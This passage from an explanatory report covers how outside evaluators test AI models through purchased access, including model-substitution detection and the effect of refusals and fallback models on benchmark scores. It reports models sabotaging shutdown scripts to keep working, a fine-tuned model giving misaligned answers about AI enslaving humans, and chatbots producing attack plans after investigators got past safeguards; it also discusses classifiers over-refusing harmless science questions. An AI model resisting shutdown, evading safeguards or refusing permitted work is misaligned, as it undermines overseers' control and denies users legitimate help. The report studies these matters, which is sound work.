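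OpenAI also caps how much an organization can spend in a month, but this hardly matters in practice to anyone with $108,000 to spend on the test. The software vendor Respan, citing OpenAI's guide, gives caps of $500, $5,000 and $200,000 for the Build, Launch and Grow tiers. A customer who stayed on Build could buy about 14,000 of the 3.6-cent answers a month and would need 18 years to collect 3 million, but customers move up to Grow automatically after buying $500 of credit in total.

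Anthropic's system is less predictable for a newcomer. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, new organizations may start in an evaluation tier with limits below the standard ones, to protect against fraud and abuse. Anthropic assigns tiers automatically, and no deposit or purchase moves an account up. Customers can request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones. An evaluator who opens a new account to stay anonymous, as Artificial Analysis does when it checks for special treatment, may therefore have to test more slowly.

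### Credits from the company under test

Free credits can help researchers with small budgets. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, has offered approved applicants up to $1,000 in credits. At 3.6 cents an answer, $1,000 pays for about 28,000 answers, more than a graduate student might otherwise be able to afford and enough for a bound of roughly one in 9,000.

The evaluator has to apply for such credits, however, so the developer learns who is testing and often what they plan to study. Even if no one cheats, the developer can favor projects it finds useful or harmless, and an evaluator who hopes for a second grant has some reason to be polite about the first results. Consumer Reports refuses free samples for much the same reasons. Credits that every customer gets are less of a problem. For example, Anthropic's Team plan includes up to $500 of API credit a month, which an evaluator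 can claim like any other subscriber.

How much a subsidy matters also depends on the result. If a subsidized evaluator publishes a prompt that makes the model write an exploit, a skeptic can try it from another account for a few cents. If the same evaluator reports 300,000 clean answers, repeating the test costs $10,800. Readers will mostly have to take that result on trust, so who paid for it matters more. Evaluators who accept credits could at least disclose them and repeat a random part of the test from an account they pay for.

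### Fine-tuning through a public service

Several of the best-known safety findings of 2025 and 2026 came from access that any customer could buy. In one study, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant never mentioned to the user. They then asked the resulting model questions unrelated to code.

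On eight questions chosen for the main test, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. These answers included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the misaligned rate was about 6%. Another language model graded the answers.

The controls make the study persuasive. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class. So the insecure code alone could not explain the misalignment, and the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in an open-weight model, so it was not limited to OpenAI's service.

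How often the effect appears depends heavily on the questions, as the gap between 20% and 6% shows. The fine-tuned models were also inconsistent and often gave good answers. Betley and colleagues said they had no full explanation, which is unsurprising because OpenAI's service didn't let them examine GPT-4o's internal states. Researchers at OpenAI, who could examine them, later traced much of the effect to internal features resembling a "toxic persona". They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it. Their results make the problem look easier to fix, but support the original finding that it exists.

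Nobody can repeat the experiment on GPT-6 Astra through an ordinary account, because OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for that model.

### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested whether models would let someone turn them off. It gave each model a series of simple math problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. A model could finish the series only by interfering with the shutdown script, for example by overwriting it.

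In the first results, from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o4-mini did so once, and the Claude and Gemini models never did. The seven runs prove that o3 could behave this way, but the ranking of the other models was uncertain. If two models had the same true rate, a gap as large as 7 to 1 would still arise by chance about one time in fifteen. Zero in 100 runs rules out only rates above 3%, so the results could not show that Claude was safer than o4-mini.

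Palisade later ran many more trials, reporting more than 100,000 across thirteen models in its paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. Under some conditions, one model interfered despite the instruction in 97% of runs (95% interval, 96% to 98%), which is too often for chance to explain.

Critics mainly disputed what the behavior meant. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the prompt gave the models conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting in their runs. Palisade found that clearer wording reduced interference but did not eliminate it in every model, and that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt. The rate therefore depended on both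 the model and the wording. More runs with the same prompt would have measured the rate more precisely, but would not have shown whether the model was protecting itself or trying to finish its work. Varying the prompt, which any API customer could do, was more informative.

### The government's covert tests

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of covert tests of four chat services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that each service took less than 12 hours to produce feasible information for planning an attack, two for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two for an attack on the electrical grid.

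The investigators used the consumer services rather than the APIs. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they had individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They started on free plans and paid for three services to get higher usage limits. Each test would end when the service produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. Prompts from government and academic sources failed on every service. The investigators then improvised follow-up questions and got past the safeguards with common techniques, which GAO did not publish. One company suspended the covert account after testing ended.

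GAO also checked the services' answers. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators did research and surveillance and consulted the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. These checks support the existence claim much better than a transcript alone would, because a chatbot's plan can be detailed but useless. GAO could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

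The tests provide little evidence of how often such attempts succeed. GAO randomly assigned two services to each scenario and tested each service once. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, one success in one attempt rules out only true success rates below 5%. GAO did not say which service produced which plan, so nobody can rank the services. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the press coverage, notes that GAO itself described the sample as not statistically significant.

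OpenAI responded with a different count. Brinsa reports that the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. That figure and GAO's one success in one test can both be right, because GAO judged the whole conversation and OpenAI judged single answers. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a conversation with 100 answers would have a 63% chance of containing at least one bad one. The two also used different standards, since an answer can comply with OpenAI's policy and still supply part of a workable plan. For someone worried about attacks, the conversation seems the better unit, because an attacker can ignore the refusals and use the other answers.

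All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. The same prompts might fail today, but outsiders can't check because GAO withheld the techniques and the model details. Withholding them was sensible, but readers have to rely on GAO's account and its expert checks for the finding.

GAO's claim about speed needs different evidence. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the services had assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. To measure the time saved, GAO would have needed a comparison group doing the same task with an ordinary search engine. The International Network treats such human uplift studies as a separate kind of evaluation. These studies use the same purchased accounts, but most of the budget would go to recruiting and supervising people.

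## Detecting a substituted or changed model

An evaluator learns little about a model from thousands of answers if a different model wrote them. The provider's software adds a model name to each reply, but that name doesn't prove which model wrote it.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways a provider could save money by substituting a model without changing the name it is sold under. The provider could serve a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy, or another company's model, for every request or only for some. Substitution isn't necessarily dishonest. An overloaded service may send some requests to a different variant, or a bug can cause the switch. Some providers announce a switch, as when a weaker model answers prompts that a safeguard has blocked.

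Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues gave several open-weight models a system prompt claiming they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models identified themselves correctly far less often. Even without that prompt, the models named only a family and a developer. They answered questions about size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time.

The strongest evidence that models are sold under false names comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which resell access to closed models, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The study tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions,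 Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Some of the 187 papers may therefore describe a model that their authors never tested. However, a fingerprint match is only probable evidence, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues neither claim to know the sellers' intent nor extend the result to the other 14 services.

### A two-sample test, step by step

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as the standard statistical question of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Most later methods build on this test or are designed to fix its weaknesses.

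The evaluator starts with a reference sample, a set of answers known to come from the advertised model. If the model has open weights, the evaluator can produce these answers on their own machine. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia snippet in one of five languages, and collected ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each prompt. The evaluator then sends the same prompts to the endpoint with the same settings and collects the same number of answers.

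The next step is to measure the distance between the two samples. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which requires some measure of how similar two answers are. They chose a crude one, the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. With similarity as a share of all positions, the distance is

MMD = S_RR + S_EE − 2 · S_RE

where S_RR is the average similarity between two reference answers, S_EE between two endpoint answers, and S_RE between one of each. If the same model wrote everything, a reference answer resembles an endpoint answer as much as it resembles another reference answer, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose instead that reference answers match each other at 30% of positions, endpoint answers match each other at 34%, and mixed pairs match at 29%. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.34 − 0.58 = 0.06.

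To test whether a distance of 0.06 is larger than chance would produce, the evaluator pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and computes the distance again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large the distance gets when the sets differ only by chance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits reach 0.06, the evaluator concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference. The test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest provider.

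With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, so it typically detected the change in about three out of four trials. A test that counts only identical answers as similar works worse, because a small sample may contain no duplicates.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's published weights, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Each test cost less than a dollar. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers used a 1% false-alarm level and flagged an endpoint only if it failed in at least half of ten repeats. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. According to the paper, Together did not see the results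 before publication.

A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why they differ or whether they are worse. Distances between endpoints were only moderately related to differences in their coding scores. Some distances were still large, and Perplexity's version of the smaller Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 was.

The test can also flag harmless differences. Cai and colleagues point out that even a reputable provider's copy of a model can be far from the reference because providers run different software. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MMD test flagged Hugging Face's copy of a Mistral model in every trial because its answers lacked a space at the start. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the copy in only 21% of trials.

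A dishonest provider can also evade the test. Ten requests to continue the same Wikipedia fragment do not look like ordinary traffic, so the provider could recognize them and send them to the real model.

### Later tests and their weak points

The rank-based uniformity test by Zhu and colleagues uses queries that look more like ordinary traffic. The evaluator sends each of 100 prompts, taken from real conversations, to the endpoint once, and generates 100 answers to each prompt on a local copy of the model. The evaluator then scores every answer by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, and finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall at any position, so the positions should spread out evenly over the 100 prompts. If they bunch up at one end, the endpoint is serving something different from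 the local copy.

Zhu and colleagues averaged their test's statistical power over every share of substituted requests, from none to all. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 when the provider had secretly added a jailbreaking system prompt, and 0.39 to 0.64 when it had cut the weights to 4 bits. For 8-bit weights it was at most 0.13, so a provider could halve the precision of a 16-bit model with little risk of being caught by this test. The test also requires access to the model's weights, and Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider that knows the method. Such a provider could use the real model to answer the prompts most likely to reveal the substitution.

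*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no access to the weights, only an official API to compare with, so it also works on resellers of closed models. It relies on obscure facts at the edge of what a model can recall. The evaluator has the official model propose questions with numerical answers, and keeps those it answers the same way each time. The answers may be wrong, but a consistent mistake is useful because other models are less likely to repeat it. The evaluator then puts the questions to the official model again and to the reseller, and flags the reseller if its answers differ from the original ones significantly more often than the official model's do.

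Claude Opus 4.6 gave answers that differed from its earlier ones on 4.3% of 681 questions. Allowing for chance in both rounds, an endpoint sold under that name would fail if roughly 8% or more of its answers differed. On one reseller's platform, 47.9% did.

Across 16 commercial models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. That result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%, but another 28 trials without a false alarm in September 2026 lower that bound to about 7%. Testing an endpoint sold as GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents once the questions exist. Fang and colleagues also tested 28 reseller endpoints and flagged seven, six of them sold as Claude. They acknowledge that KBF does not protect against a reseller that recognizes every test question and forwards it to the real model.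 Evaluators can make the questions harder to recognize by generating new ones and rewording them.

IRIS, presented in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), identifies a model from its responses to requests for random numbers or strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and their biases differ from model to model. The evaluator collects labeled strings from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. Among 17 commercial models, the classifier named the right one 68% of the time after a single request and 98% after 32. IRIS can also estimate what share of requests went to a substitute. However, closely related models are hard to tell apart, and a reseller might learn to spot the test because few ordinary customers ask for random digits. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite work showing that a weaker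 model can be fine-tuned to fool fingerprint tests.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the most cautious of these methods. Honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, default system prompts and repetition penalties. These settings tend to shift all of an endpoint's answers together, whereas a substitute that handles some of the requests adds individual answers that look strange. The evaluator therefore uses a local copy of the advertised model to score how improbable each answer is, finds the temperature at which the whole batch looks most normal, and counts the answers that still lie more than three standard deviations out. An endpoint fails if it has more of these outliers than the real model usually produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

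On 26 endpoints serving the advertised model, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. A test takes 200 requests, costs less than 16 cents and runs in a few minutes on one GPU (the type of chip that runs these models). Like the rank-based test, it requires the weights. A provider could evade it by choosing a substitute whose output closely resembles the advertised model's, such as the previous release.

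Each of these groups found that its own method beat the older ones, but they disagree about what was wrong with those. Fang and colleagues tried the MMD test on honest endpoints with various system prompts and temperatures, and it raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the same test to tolerate such variation, its power against a 10% substitution fell to zero. Both results are plausible. A test that treats one exact setup as the reference will flag honest providers that use another, but allowing for every legitimate setup may leave the test unable to detect any substitution. An evaluator who knows the endpoint's settings can make the test more sensitive by using a narrower reference.

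### When only some requests go elsewhere

Suppose a provider sends 1% of requests, picked at random, to a cheaper model. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, the probability that none of an evaluator's 300 requests reaches the cheaper model is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

Meeting it isn't enough, because the evaluator also has to notice. If a fraction q of the substitute's answers look wrong for the advertised model, and the evaluator accepts a risk δ of missing the substitution, Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that

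n = ln(1/δ) / (ε · q)

requests are sufficient. With δ = 5% and ε = 1%, this gives 300 requests if every substituted answer stands out, and about 1,200 if only a quarter do. The formula assumes that a single strange answer triggers the alarm. To keep false alarms below 5% over 1,200 requests, the real model must produce such an answer less than once in 24,000 tries. Few pairs of models are likely to be that distinct. When their answers overlap heavily, the cost grows with 1/ε², so finding a 1% substitution takes 100 times as many requests as finding a 10% one.

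Published tests have mostly used larger shares of substituted answers. Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a quantized copy. To detect substitution 95% of the time, KBF needed 15% to 34% of the answers to come from a budget model, or 22% to 55% from a model of similar quality. In simulations with 80 requests, IRIS detected a 30% substitution about 85% of the time, not counting the fifth of model pairs that were hardest to tell apart.

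API-TAIL does better on small shares, but how well it works depends on the substitute. The table shows how often it detected substitutes for the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B using 200 ordinary requests and answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another developer) | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller model, same family) | 69% | 99% | 100% |
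| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release, outside provider) | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release, developer's own platform) | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows describe the same model on two platforms, so whether the test works can depend even on how a provider runs the substitute. Doubling the number of requests did not help in the last case.

Substituting another model on 1% of requests hardly matters for many evaluations, because a measured failure rate of 3% would be wrong by at most about one percentage point. It also saves the provider less than 1% of its computing costs. Substitution is a bigger concern when the routing isn't random. A provider could divert only long requests, or only those sent at busy times, and a test that used short prompts on a quiet morning would miss the substitution no matter how many it sent. The rank-based test and API-TAIL can avoid this problem because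 both work on single answers to ordinary prompts. An evaluator with access to the weights could run them on the evaluation's own answers instead of sending separate identity questions.

### Open weights as a reference

Differences between providers of the same open-weight model are normal. IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving one such model, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to quantization and differences in low-level software. Most customers would find it more useful to know whether these differences make the answers worse.

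The Endpoint Accuracy Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on August 4, measures this. The firm runs a model's official weights according to the developer's instructions, then scores each provider's endpoint as a percentage of its own copy's score. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes three equally weighted tests: 500 tasks that require the model to call software tools, 250 hard exam questions, and 25 questions about long documents. With repeats, each endpoint completes 4,250 task runs. The method is impractical on a $5,000 budget because the long documents alone come to about 25 million input tokens and each reference copy runs on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

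Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference within the margin of error. The worst GLM-5.2 endpoints scored at most half the reference on the exam questions because they cut answers off before the model finished reasoning. Some endpoints for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool tasks, against 37% for the reference. Artificial Analysis points to differences in how providers handle tool calls.

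None of these causes involves a different model. Customers can use the index to choose an endpoint, but it can't establish which model the endpoint runs, because a substitute that scored equally well would pass. Cai and colleagues found that benchmark scores often barely change when a provider quantizes a model. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% with 8-bit weights. Each index result is also dated, because providers keep changing their software.

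### Closed models and the seller's own word

Only the developer and its cloud partners can run GPT-6 Astra or Claude, so an evaluator's only reference is text those companies supply. KBF and IRIS use the official API's output as their reference. They can show that a reseller's answers don't match OpenAI's, but not that OpenAI is serving the model its documentation describes. If OpenAI had swapped the model before the evaluator collected the reference sample, later answers from its API would still match that sample.

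Amazon and Google also sell Claude, so an evaluator could learn a little more by comparing Claude's answers on their services with those from Anthropic's API. Agreement would make a fault at one company less likely, but the comparison would miss a change that Anthropic had made everywhere. Differences would be hard to interpret, because the companies may run the model on different hardware.

Secure hardware could supply the missing evidence. A trusted execution environment is part of a chip that isolates a program and its data, even from the machine's owner. The chip can issue an attestation, a signed statement of what software it has loaded, and a customer can check the signature against the manufacturer's key.

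An attestation of the chip alone does not identify the model. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes Nvidia's attestation as showing that a GPU is a genuine Nvidia GPU running in confidential mode. To identify the model, the provider must also include a digest of the weights, a short code computed from the files that changes if the files change. The server in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) loads a model only if its files match the digests in the attested software.

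For closed models, *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to do this without revealing the weights. A benchmark program running in secure hardware first tests the weights, and a certificate links their digest to the scores. An open-source server, also running in secure hardware, then computes the digest of the secret weights and adds it to the signed evidence, so the customer knows that the served model is the one that was tested. The scheme in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) signs the system prompt, input and output together with the digest, so the evidence covers an individual answer.

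The digest would let two evaluators working months apart show that they had tested the same weights. Every customer could make the same check, so a provider would gain nothing by recognizing an evaluator, even one with an anonymous account. However, the digest would not reveal the model's training data, and customers would have to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the provider.

The main obstacle to attestation is that the provider has to offer it, because an API customer can't add it from outside. The slowdown seems to be a smaller problem. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of about 3% in total output with 64 simultaneous requests, although the first token took 16% longer to arrive. They used a small model on a single GPU, and a frontier model spread over many GPUs might lose more.

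Alternatives without secure hardware also need the provider's cooperation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) relies on verifiable computation, in which the provider supplies mathematical evidence that it ran the model correctly. Older proofs were far too slow; Gao and colleagues cite one that took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose putting a secret watermark in the reasoning summary that a model shows the user. An auditor with the key can check the summary, but a provider could still have the right model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

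### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An evaluator can check whether a model has changed by running the same two-sample test with last month's answers as the reference. Gao and colleagues suggest this use, and it works for closed models. Even from a top model, 250 answers of 50 tokens each cost well under a dollar, though they cost more if the model reasons before answering.

The evaluator has to collect the reference answers before the change. Spreading the collection over several days helps keep ordinary variation between servers from being mistaken for a new model. A weekly test at the 5% level will also raise two or three false alarms a year on a model that never changes, so an alarm is a reason to test again with fresh answers before publishing.

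The watermark that Anthropic added to three existing models in November 2026 would be a good trial of the MMD test. The test has detected one common type of watermark, but it would probably miss other types, which barely change the overall pattern of answers.

The best-known study of drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers appeared to fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran as delivered dropped from 52% to 10%. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse and took the paper as proof.

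The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had confused changed behavior with lost capability. The prime test used only prime numbers. When they tried non-prime numbers, the March version still tended to answer "prime" and the June version "not prime", so neither seemed to be working out the answer. The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running directly, and the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

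In their revised paper, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on an even mix of prime and composite numbers. Its accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, about what guessing would achieve. The March score suggests that the earlier version had not just been guessing, so the objection was only partly right about the primes. They traced part of the drop to the June version being less likely to work step by step when told to. The objection was right about the code, since the June code did better than the March code once the formatting was removed.

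Rerunning old prompts can show that a model's behavior has changed. To claim that the model has lost an ability, an evaluator also has to try other prompts and accept other answer formats. The distinction matters less to a customer whose software passes code written by the model straight to another program, because a change in formatting would break the software even if the model could still write correct code.

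### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic confirmed two bugs in a notice quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). One had affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, and the other had affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic later added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models in *Model output quality* (2025).

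According to a postmortem Anthropic published on September 17, some Sonnet 4 requests had gone to servers set up for a coming version with a context window of a million tokens. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made it more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The other two faults sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made the software skip the most probable next token.

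Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, but the detailed account of three unrelated bugs makes it fairly credible. InfoQ (2025) notes that running one service on three hardware platforms is difficult. A fault on any of the three could affect responses served under the same model name.

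The case shows how hard such faults are to catch. If each request had been routed independently, 300 requests would have had a 91% chance of reaching at least one wrong server, even at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%. But the routing was sticky, so after one request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. One evaluator might have seen many bad answers and another none. A misrouted answer could also be good. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic said that its own evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An outside benchmark that reports only a final score would probably have missed it too.

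### Redirected names and retired models

The servers in that episode changed while the model names stayed the same, so a snapshot that fixes the weights doesn't guarantee the same answers. Providers sometimes point an existing name to a new model. In May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the dated name of the March preview, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, to it. Google had labeled both as previews, so it had not promised stability, but an evaluator who reported the name from the request would have credited the results to the wrong model.

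Evaluators can no longer run new comparisons on a model once its provider retires it. In March 2023, OpenAI gave customers three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, its code-writing model, which researchers had used in about a hundred papers. After protests, it kept Codex available to researchers through an application program, which let them repeat some experiments, but only with OpenAI's permission.

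Evaluators can limit the damage to their results when a model changes or is withdrawn by publishing every prompt and answer with its date and settings, as long as the prompts are safe to release. While the model is still available, others can regrade the published answers or compare them with new ones. After it is withdrawn, they can still check the grading, but not whether the model would give the same answers again.

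## Refusals and fallback models that hide what a model can do

A provider can also replace a model openly. Since June 2026, when a customer asks one of Anthropic's strongest public models about certain subjects, the company may refuse the request or have a weaker Claude model answer it. The reply includes the name of the model that wrote it, so this is not fraud, but the evaluator still ends up with answers from two models or with missing answers.

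### What happens to a flagged prompt

A safeguard classifier sits between the customer and the model, and can block a reply before it starts or cut it off partway through. When the classifier flags a request for an exploit, the provider either refuses the request or sends it to a weaker fallback model. When the classifier misses the request (a false negative), the main model answers normally, unless the model itself refuses. A classifier can also flag a harmless request (a false positive), which is the usual problem for people testing medical or scientific knowledge.

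According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refused API request returns a normal response, not an error. The response usually includes one of five categories: cyberattacks, dangerous biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. The evaluator can resend the prompt to another Claude model or set the API to do so automatically.

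Suppose an evaluator sends 100 chemistry questions and gets 100 refusals. The refusals show what a customer would receive for such questions, but not how well the model can answer them. If a weaker fallback model answers instead, the evaluator might get 85 correct answers. That score describes the product well, but it measures the weaker model's ability in chemistry, not the stronger one's.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

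Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which had classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies got Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

Anthropic argued that a model this strong could give attackers help they couldn't get from a search engine, and that a security professional and a criminal may ask the same question. It also argued that attackers who stand to make money would work hard to get around filters, so the filters had to be broad. In biology, the company had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related questions, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to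 the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers were stricter than ideal and would catch harmless requests, but preferred this to delaying the release. It said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback.

Evaluators could easily miss the automatic fallback in Anthropic's own apps. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event instead of in the answer. An evaluator who saved only the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

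The API's opt-in fallback seems to have confused at least one research team. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports 1,945 refusals and notes that Opus 4.8 answered none of the refused requests, although Anthropic's release documentation described a fallback. Most likely, the team had not switched the fallback on.

Another safeguard was invisible at first. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's original plan to make Fable 5 less effective at developing frontier language models. Anthropic expected this limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An evaluator testing the model's skill at AI research could have measured a weakened version with no sign of it in the replies. Anthropic soon announced that it would make the safeguard visible. The change log of the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's tests and risks,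 confirms that flagged requests now fall back to an Opus model.

### How the scoring rule decides the ranking

Evaluators had to decide how to score a refusal. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 refused so many biology and cybersecurity tasks that the benchmarking company let Opus 4.8 answer the refused tasks. With this fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and placed second. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 55.56% and placed 94th when refusals counted as failures.

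The first of these is a blended score:

blended score = (1 − f) · M + f · F

Here f is the share of tasks the fallback model answered, M is the main model's score on the tasks it answered, and F is the fallback's score on the rest. Counting refusals as failures sets F to zero, so the strict score is (1 − f) · M.

If the two GPQA scores come from the same run, they put limits on how many questions Fable 5 refused. The scores differ by f · F, or 37.6 points, which is the share of all questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 refused them. Fable 5 therefore refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most 44.4%, because it answered 55.6% correctly itself. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was between 89% and 100%, so the fall to 94th place came almost entirely from the classifiers.

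The strict score describes the service a customer gets by leaving the fallback off, and the blended score describes the service with it switched on, so neither scoring rule is wrong. The choice made little difference to the overall Vals Index, which covers mostly other subjects. Fable 5 scored 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without.

Artificial Analysis included all fallback answers in Fable 5's score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. Fallback to Opus 4.8 occurred on about 8% of tasks overall, 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions, and 2% on GDPval-AA, which consists of real-world work tasks. Anthropic's figure of under 5% is compatible with the 8%, because Anthropic counted customer sessions, and benchmarks probably contain more science than ordinary traffic. For the later Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that the fallback served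 about 4% of output tokens. Because this is a share of tokens and the 8% is a share of tasks, comparing them can't establish whether fallback became rarer.

Refusals can also change the ranking among models that all refuse often. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well language models can simulate an environment by producing the observations an AI agent would receive from it. Four Claude models refused a large share of the items, and the stated reason was nearly always "violative cyber content". In the table, the strict score is the score excluding refusals, multiplied by the share of items the model did not refuse.

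| Model | Items refused | Score with refusals removed | Strict score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 45% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 44% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80% | 37% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 scores higher than Opus 5 under the strict rule, which counts refusals against a model, but lower when refusals are removed. *GlobeBench* uses the strict rule because a simulator that declines to respond is useless in practice. That suits someone choosing a simulator, but not someone who wants to know which model understands the environment better.

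### Why the answered tasks are not a random sample

Removing the refused tasks to measure the model alone can bias the result, because the classifier picks tasks by subject rather than at random, and subjects differ in difficulty. Even within biology, it may stop the advanced questions and let the elementary ones through, which would make the model look better than it is. The model would look worse if the classifier stopped the easy ones.

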